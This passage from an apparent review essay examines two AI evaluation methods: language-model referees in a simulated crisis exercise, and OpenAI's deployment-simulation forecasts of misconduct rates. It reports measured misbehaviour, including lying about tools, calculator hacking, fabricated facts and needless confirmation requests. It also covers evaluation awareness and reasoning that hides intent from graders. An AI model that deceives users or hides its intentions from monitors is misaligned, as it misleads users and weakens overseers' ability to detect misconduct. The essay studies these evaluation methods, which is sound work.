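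Each action comes with the player's estimate of its chance of success and a list of points for and against. Under the rulebook, an estimate of p per cent gives a difficulty of (100 − p) ÷ 5 + 1, rounded and kept between 1 and 20. The bonus is the number of points for minus the number against, limited to between −3 and 3, plus any adjustment for the player's resources. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the bonus is at least the difficulty.

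In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60% chance, so the difficulty is 40 ÷ 5 + 1 = 9. The player rolls a 10 and adds a bonus of 2, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action and the same roll, set the difficulty at 12 with no bonus, so the action failed.

The two rulings are closer than their outcomes suggest. The rulebook requires a roll of at least 7, a 70% chance, and Gemini's ruling requires at least 12, a 45% chance. The outcomes differ only on rolls of 7 to 11, which come up 25% of the time. Over many rolls, the share of outcomes that change between two referees is therefore about equal to the average gap between the chances they assign.

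The rulebook's own rulings are not a standard of correctness, because its formula starts from the player's claim, so a player who exaggerates gets an easier target. An umpire's table normally rests on independent data. Without the bonuses, the formula would return the claimed odds, but the bonuses raised the average chance from the 58.5% that players claimed to 74.3%.

### How often a referee disagrees with itself

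Epstein compared the rulebook with a single model's semi-rigid rulings, which started from the rulebook's numbers, and with its free rulings on the same information. The single referees were Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. There was also a panel of four models, each ruling freely without seeing the others' answers, and the median of their rulings was the panel's ruling.

Both single referees then ruled on everything a second time. The table gives the share of outcomes that changed (the noise floor) and 95% ranges for the difference between methods.

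| Referee | Semi-rigid | Free | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 13.0 (9.5 to 16.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% | 7.4 (3.4 to 11.6) |

In a game of 42 actions, a rerun would change one to three outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and about six under free adjudication.

Epstein acknowledges that a referee starting from a fixed number was likely to vary less, so the informative result is the size of the difference. Copying the rulebook doesn't fully explain that difference. Opus kept the rulebook's difficulty in only 16.4% of its semi-rigid rulings and Gemini in 92.9%, yet Opus was more consistent, evidently because it made much the same adjustments each time.

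Semi-rigid adjudication was more consistent in this exercise, but the number that made it so came from the player. Gemini's difficulties followed the players' claims very closely under semi-rigid adjudication (a correlation of −0.93) and only loosely under free adjudication (−0.31). If the agent being tested supplied the estimates, a semi-rigid referee might be more consistent but also easier to mislead. Taking the estimates from a table built from independent data would avoid this.

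The reruns took place six weeks after the first runs, and the developers may have updated the hosted models in between. Some of the measured noise may therefore reflect changes in the models.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found a similar figure with a different kind of test, in which two small OpenAI models chose between the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's own majority, and two single runs would disagree somewhat more often than that. Part of the variation came from swapping the order of the answers, and Epstein's reruns did not include this swap. Instability varied widely between questions. For each model, at most 4 to 6% of verdicts went against the majority on half the questions, but one question reached 56% for one model. If the stability of rulings in a refereed test varies as much, rerunning them would show which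 ones are fragile.

An evaluator who wants the flexibility of free adjudication could ask the referee for odds several times before each roll and use the median. Yagubyan found that 11 repetitions were needed, on average, for a 95% chance of matching the majority result of all 50. Repetition reduces noise but not bias. *Reliability without Validity* describes the extreme case, in which a model that always prefers whichever answer comes first would agree with itself perfectly.

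### What changing the model adds

Replacing Opus with Gemini changed 7.7% of outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and 17.5% under free adjudication. Much of this is noise, since two identical referees would also disagree. Epstein therefore subtracts the average of the two models' noise floors, which leaves 3.3 and 2.8 percentage points.

The remainder is the average squared difference between the two referees' chances of passing an action. Suppose that on a given action and roll, referee A passes the action with probability a and referee B with probability b. A disagrees with its own rerun with probability 2a(1 − a), and B with probability 2b(1 − b). The two disagree with each other with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (a − b)². An excess of 3 points could therefore mean that the referees always rule in opposite ways on 3%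 of actions and have identical chances of passing the rest, or that their chances differ by about 17 percentage points on every action (0.17² ≈ 0.03).

The excess is uncertain because it rests on nine games that reuse much of the same text. When Epstein left out one game at a time to estimate the uncertainty, the range included zero under both methods. The comparison also mixes two set-ups. The model swap called Opus directly, but the reruns used to measure its noise ran inside Claude Code, which adds its own instructions and tools.

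### Similar totals with different winners

The next table compares each referee's outcomes with the rulebook's. For Opus, it uses the direct calls. The last two columns can be calculated from the pass counts and the number of changed outcomes.

| Referee | Actions passed, of 378 | Changed from fail to pass | Changed from pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | 271 | – | – |
| Gemini, semi-rigid | 279 | 13 | 5 |
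| Opus, semi-rigid | 265 | 7 | 13 |
| Gemini, free | 251 | 12 | 32 |
| Opus, free | 287 | 27 | 11 |
| Panel of four | 279 | 24 | 16 |

The panel changed 40 outcomes, but the number of passes rose by only 8, which moved the pass rate from 72% to 74%. Comparing only the pass rates would miss most of the disagreement between the panel and the rulebook. If the actions belonged to different agents, those 40 changes could alter which agent scored higher.

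Epstein concludes that neither the method nor the model much affects a referee's average generosity. That holds when the two methods are averaged together, but the table shows a larger difference between the models under free adjudication. Opus passed 36 more actions than Gemini, and of the 66 outcomes on which they differed, 51 favored the player under Opus. Noise alone should have split them about evenly. Rulings within a game aren't independent, because each referee sees its own earlier ones, but a separate free run of Opus inside Claude Code passed 280 actions, also many more than Gemini. Under semi-rigid adjudication, Gemini was more generous than Opus. An evaluator therefore can't call one model lenient and the other strict without specifying the adjudication method.

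### Counting the rulings behind a conclusion

The original exercise had four published findings, including that the next generation of agents resumed its predecessors' work. Epstein traced each finding to the rulings that produced it and counted how many of the nine games would still produce it under each new referee. The program that did the counting first had to reproduce every recorded resource total and finding from the original logs.

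| Finding | Rulings behind it | Games, under the rulebook | Games, first run of six AI referees | Reruns that changed the count, of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The players adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| The lab gives investigators access to a phase it had kept private | 76 | 3 | 2–3 | 2 |
| The next generation of agents resumes the work | 15 | 6 | 6–9 | 4 |
| Investigators say that reasoning records may not explain the agents' acts | 11 | 8 | 7–8 | 1 |

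The finding about the next generation depends on one named action, which the referee rules on 15 times across the nine games. If each ruling has a 13.5% chance of changing in a rerun, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.865¹⁵, or 89%. At Opus's semi-rigid noise floor of 2.9%, that chance is 36%. The count went up in one rerun and down in the other three, so the referees' inconsistency can move this finding in either direction.

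The release condition takes effect when a total accumulated over many actions reaches a threshold. At a noise floor of 13.5%, a rerun would change about 26 of the 190 rulings, or three per game. Because some changes raise the total and others lower it, they rarely move a game across the threshold. The count fell only once, to eight games, when Gemini ruled freely for the second time.

Epstein recommends counting the rulings behind every conclusion before arguing about the quality of the referee. This is useful and takes little effort, but the count alone doesn't show how fragile a conclusion is. The finding that rests on 11 rulings was steadier than the one that rests on 15, and the one that rests on 76 changed twice. Fragility also depends on how close the deciding rulings were and how far the total was from the threshold. Epstein offers the rule as a hypothesis, which is appropriate for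 four findings from one exercise.

### What a panel of models adds

On one action, the panel's four members set difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12 and gave bonuses of 3, 3, 9 and 6. The resulting chances of success were 50, 65, 65 and 75%, so the two members whose difficulties were furthest apart gave the action the same chance. Epstein's first version combined rulings by taking the median difficulty and the median bonus separately, which could pair numbers that no member had chosen together. Taking the median of the chances instead changed 307 of the 378 rulings.

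Removing one member changed 3.8% of the panel's outcomes on average, and no member had much more influence than the others. The 3.8% is lower than the 7.9% that changed when one semi-rigid referee replaced another, but removing one of four members is also a much smaller change. Epstein did not rerun the panel, so its noise floor is unknown.

Members from different companies may also share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A panel of n models whose errors have an average correlation of r is worth about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent models. The correlation on the main set of sentences was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.21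 among ten models, so the ten were worth about 3.5. At these correlations, a panel of four would be worth 1.8 to 2.5 independent referees. Both studies tested graders against reference answers, so the figures for referees could differ.

In Kohli's tests, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. But evaluators can't easily replace the panel with the best model, because they need reference answers to identify it, and a simulated crisis has none.

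Epstein had expected disagreement within the panel to reveal which rulings were fragile, but it barely predicted departures from the rulebook. The panel departed from the rulebook's outcome on 9.1% of actions where its members' estimates were close together and 10.5% where they were far apart, and the correlation was only 0.02. These figures don't fully test fragility, because only a rerun could show whether a divided panel was more likely to change its own rulings. In Kohli's tests, agreement was some evidence that a ruling was correct, since the panel was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 72.0% of all items.

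The panel's members could also answer that they were not sure, and Epstein counted any stated confidence below 0.4 as such an answer. None of the 1,511 individual rulings counted as unsure. The lowest confidence was 0.56, although the most and least generous members were more than 35 percentage points apart on 86 actions. It is unclear whether abstentions would reflect real doubt or only compliance if a prompt pressed the models to consider abstaining.

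### Limits of the experiment

The exercise has no correct answers, and no human panel ruled on the same actions. The experiment therefore can't show whether semi-rigid rulings are more accurate than free ones, or whether the rulebook's generosity is a mistake. Epstein plans to have two war gamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the models' rulings, which would begin to address this.

All the evidence comes from one scenario. The fixed script lets us attribute each changed outcome to the referee, but even the recount of the four findings therefore assumes that every later action stays as written. The models were also given less information than a human umpire would have. They received the briefing, the action, the player's resources and their own earlier rulings, but not the full state of the game. Epstein has not tested whether the results carry over to ordinary grading of AI work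 with a rubric.

Epstein founded the Long Game Project, the consultancy that made the exercise and the software that ran it, and discloses that it could profit if more people adopt these methods. Anthropic's Claude wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper, and a Claude model was one of the referees. None of this shows the results are wrong. The rulings and scripts are available on request, but a replication by an independent team on another exercise would be more persuasive.

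### The adjudication statement

Epstein proposes that evaluators publish a short adjudication statement with eight items. The experiment supports some of them much better than others.

| Item | What the evaluator reports | Support from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Method | How far the referee may depart from the rules, and whether it may abstain | Good for departing from the rules: both models were less consistent when ruling freely |
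| Referee | The model's version, settings and surrounding software | Weak: the effect of the software was not distinguishable from noise |
| Rubric | The full text and the order of the items | Not tested |
| Agreement | How often another referee rules differently | Partial: two models, nine games |
| Referee's share | Its share of the variation in results, or of the final score | Weak: averages hid differences between referees |
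| Human audit | Who checked how many rulings, and how often they disagreed | Not tested |
| Count | The number of rulings behind each conclusion | Suggestive: four findings |
| Noise floor | The share of rulings that change in a rerun | Good: measured for two models under two methods |

Other studies support two of the less tested items. Yagubyan found that rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested, which is a reason to publish the exact prompt. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models grading safety sometimes agreed on most records even though their agreement beyond chance was close to zero. Two graders who each label 95% of records safe at random will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Evaluators should therefore report agreement both before and after correcting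 for chance.

It can be falsely reassuring to find that the referee accounts for a small share of the variation. Epstein attributes 1.0% of the variation in the chances of success to the choice of model, 0.2% to the method and 5.6% to the combination of the two. Yet Opus and Gemini, ruling freely, differed by 36 passes. The number of outcomes that change in each direction when the referee changes is easier to interpret.

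Epstein's own statement omits the exact model versions and temperature settings because nobody recorded them, and it reports no human audit because none was done. Most of the items take little effort if evaluators plan for them, but the noise floor requires a second run and the audit requires people's time.

### Dividing the score between ledger and referee

Epstein also recommends having a program score everything it can check, such as broken constraints and tool calls, and having a model score only the rest. If the model decides 15% of the score, replacing it with another model can change the total by at most 15% of the scale, though that could still reverse the ranking of two agents with close scores. This limit follows from arithmetic, as the experiment did not test splitting the scoring this way.

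The limit holds for a grader but not for a referee, because a program may calculate the whole score from events that the referee's rulings produced. In Epstein's exercise, a program adds up the resources without error, but 190 rulings determine whether the total meets the release condition. The bank balance in Vending-Bench likewise depends partly on the model that plays the suppliers. For tests like these, evaluators would also need to report how many ledger entries depend on a ruling.

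## Forecasts from simulated deployment checked against real use

A developer can check some predictions about a model by counting how often it misbehaves once people are using it, whereas Epstein's exercise had no correct answers to compare the rulings with. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used a method called deployment simulation to forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. Less of each test is invented than in a Petri audit, because every test starts from a real conversation.

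### How the method works

Suppose GPT-5.4 is about to replace GPT-5.2. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. A grader model checks these replies for each kind of misconduct, and the share it flags for each kind is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies.

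The test ends after one reply, so no model has to play the user. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. The grader looked for 20 kinds of misconduct, of which eleven are types of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts don't cover them.

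### Comparison with a guess of no change

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates over three releases. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because some kinds of misconduct are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so any forecast that ranks the common kinds above the rare ones will correlate well with them. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates. GPT-5.2's old rates, used as a forecast without simulation, have a correlation of 0.87 and also a median error of about 1.5.

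Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this guess of no change, but the results did not support it. If the grader flags K of N real replies and the forecast rate was q, the forecast's score is −[K ln q + (N − K) ln(1 − q)] ÷ N. A lower score means the forecast gave the observed result a higher probability. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A few common categories dominate this average. The simulation would have come out ahead without the fabricated facts category, though nobody could have justified excluding it beforehand.

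The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misconduct | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

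Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, so "no change" is a good prediction. The simulation's forecast was closer to the real rate than that prediction in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Large changes matter most for a decision about release, but nobody knows before the release which categories will have them.

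An evaluator has only the forecasts to rely on. Six of them differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of about two or more. In four of the six, the real rate moved in the direction forecast, but in three of them the old rate was closer to the real rate than the forecast was. A forecast of a large change was therefore a reason to investigate, but poor evidence of the change's size.

### Comparison with OpenAI's older tests

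The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI builds from difficult conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These tests cover nine kinds of harmful content. Over the three releases, 13 of the 27 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts for 7. The simulation was wrong about sexual content in GPT-5.2, predicting a fall when the rate rose by two-thirds.

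Three of the older tests' six misses concern extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism tests, so they predicted no change, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. Without extremism, simulated deployment has a much smaller lead, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10 for the older tests. But the ties also reflect a real fault in the older tests, because the rate of extremist content in real use rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 while the test score stayed perfect. For the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance, with 8 and 9 correct.

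The researchers also used the older tests' scores to forecast rates for GPT-5.4, by fitting a line through the results of three earlier models. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation of their second hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the older tests' forecasts after seeing the results. A line fitted to only three points is also a weak baseline.

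Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The results above use the April forecasts. The March forecasts also did not beat the guess of no change, and their advantage over the older tests could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

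### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, the researchers ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied again to conversations from its own period of use. Call the original forecast F, the rate in this second simulation S and the real rate R. Then

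F ÷ R = (F ÷ S) × (S ÷ R).

F and S come from the same model and simulation, so F/S measures the effect of the change in conversations. S and R come from the same model and period, so S/R measures the effect of the simulated environment. The two effects can partly cancel. If R is 40, S is 20 and F is 30, the environment halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by half, so the forecast is only a quarter too low.

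The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in this error (21 ÷ 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's own, and say they have since fixed this.

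Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at finding new misconduct. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. However, the method badly underestimated the same behaviour in a later model.

Changes in how people use a model still matter. Misconduct rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during those weeks. The researchers suggest sampling conversations only from the most recent period.

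The forecasts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are based on comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which cancels any bias the two share. If both simulations halve every rate, a real rise from 40 to 60 appears as a rise from 20 to 30, and the predicted increase of 50% is still right. The comparison doesn't help if the simulation suppresses a behaviour almost entirely. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is reassuring only if the repairs to the software worked.

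### The unverified GPT-5.5 forecasts

The method could next be tested on a new release, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, contains forecasts for the model and warns that the method was experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

By July, OpenAI had measured GPT-5.5's real rates, but it said in the GPT-5.6 card that it couldn't fairly compare them with the April forecasts because the simulation software had changed so much. For harassment, OpenAI forecast about 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 in April and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. It found no significant difference between the two models in this category, so most of the drop must come from how it produced the figures.

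OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks in later cards. To do so, it would have to keep each version of the measuring procedure until the model has been in use for a few weeks. The published method already requires this, since its last step is to repeat the same measurement after release.

OpenAI used the new data for a narrower check, comparing GPT-5.5's real rates of misconduct with the rates in a simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for the other misconduct. This tests the simulated environment but not the forecast, because the conversations came from when the model was already in use.

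### Simulating a coding agent's tools

A chat reply often needs no tools, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model make those calls on live systems, where it could do the damage the test is meant to predict, so a language model acting as referee has to supply the results.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of sessions originally run with GPT-5.4, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had four aids:

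- the record of the original session, so that it could repeat the result of an identical call or reproduce a failed connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where it could run commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

With these aids, the referee can often run the command and report what happened, instead of having to make up a plausible file system as Petri's referee does.

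The researchers measured realism with a discriminator test, in which GPT-5.4 saw the opening of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the researchers tested seemed to help by itself, and the benefits added up.

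### A contest between simulator and discriminator

Over eight rounds, the researchers had AI agents alternately rewrite the simulator's prompt to fool the discriminator and the discriminator's prompt to detect the simulator. The discriminator tests the model that adjudicates the simulated world, somewhat as a red team would. If the discriminator stayed fixed, the simulator's prompt might become tuned to that discriminator's weaknesses, and strengthening the discriminator makes this harder.

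Even so, a score of 50% doesn't prove that the predicted rates of misconduct are right. Suppose that 1% of real sessions contain an unusual tool failure, that agents misbehave only after such failures, and that the simulator never produces one. A perfect discriminator would recognise the real ending in that 1% of pairs and guess in the rest, so it would be right 50.5% of the time. The simulator would then score 49.5%, the same as in the experiment, while predicting no misconduct.

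The discriminator may also miss differences that affect the agent. It was the same model as the simulator, so both may make the same mistakes about what a tool result should look like. The endings also came from different agents, and if the discriminator rated GPT-5.5's work as more realistic than GPT-5.4's, this could have hidden flaws in the tool results. The original record is least useful when the new agent acts differently from the old one, which is when new kinds of misconduct are most likely.

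Comparing misconduct rates in simulated and real sessions is a more direct test. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, its misconduct rates were roughly within the margin of error of those in the real sessions. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulation, and that monitoring of real sessions by OpenAI staff showed an increase of similar size. This is encouraging evidence that simulation can predict the direction of a change, though the card gives no figures for the comparison.

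Later simulations were easier to detect. The discriminator took the simulated ending for the real one in 42% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol was the discriminator in both cases, so detection may have become easier more because the discriminator was better than because the simulator was worse.

### Whether the models noticed

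Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored.

| Measure | Real use | Simulated chat | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the record as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
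| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in ability tests |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The simulated chats were close to real use on all three measures. This is unsurprising, because everything the model read before replying came from a real conversation. The traditional tests were often recognizable as tests from their format, such as exam questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

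The results for coding agents are less reassuring. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so the gap may partly reflect Astra's greater tendency to mention that it might be in a test. For this reason, OpenAI considers the discriminator score more informative. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of reasoning about grading and monitoring in simulated and real use. Measuring Astra's test awareness in its own real sessions would show how much of the gap comes from the simulation.

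### What the forecasts can miss

The same grader produces both the forecast and the rate measured in real use, so its mistakes can make a forecast look accurate. Suppose a model lies in 500 of every 100,000 replies and the grader catches 40% of the lies. The forecast and the measured rate could both be 200 per 100,000, while the true rate is 2.5 times as high. False alarms have the same effect. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 adds 10 per 100,000 to both rates, which is more than GPT-5.4's whole measured rate in five of the 20 categories.

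The graders for dishonesty and similar misconduct read the model's reasoning, so they also depend on its intentions appearing there. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, so some of the drop in flags could come from misconduct that the graders no longer detect. Undetected misconduct is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's separate tests, some of which judge the agent's actions.

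The method is unlikely to catch rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the rate afterwards, but this works only if evaluators can tell which conversations are risky.

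Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities. If a new model can run a business for a week, few people will have asked its predecessor to do so. The four models in the study were similar enough for old conversations to remain useful, but the researchers caution against assuming this will hold after a sudden jump in ability.

Outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private, so the researchers used 100,000 conversations from WildChat instead, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With these, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This precision is enough to tell common misconduct from rare misconduct, but not to verify a developer's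 claim that a new model misbehaves half as often as the last.
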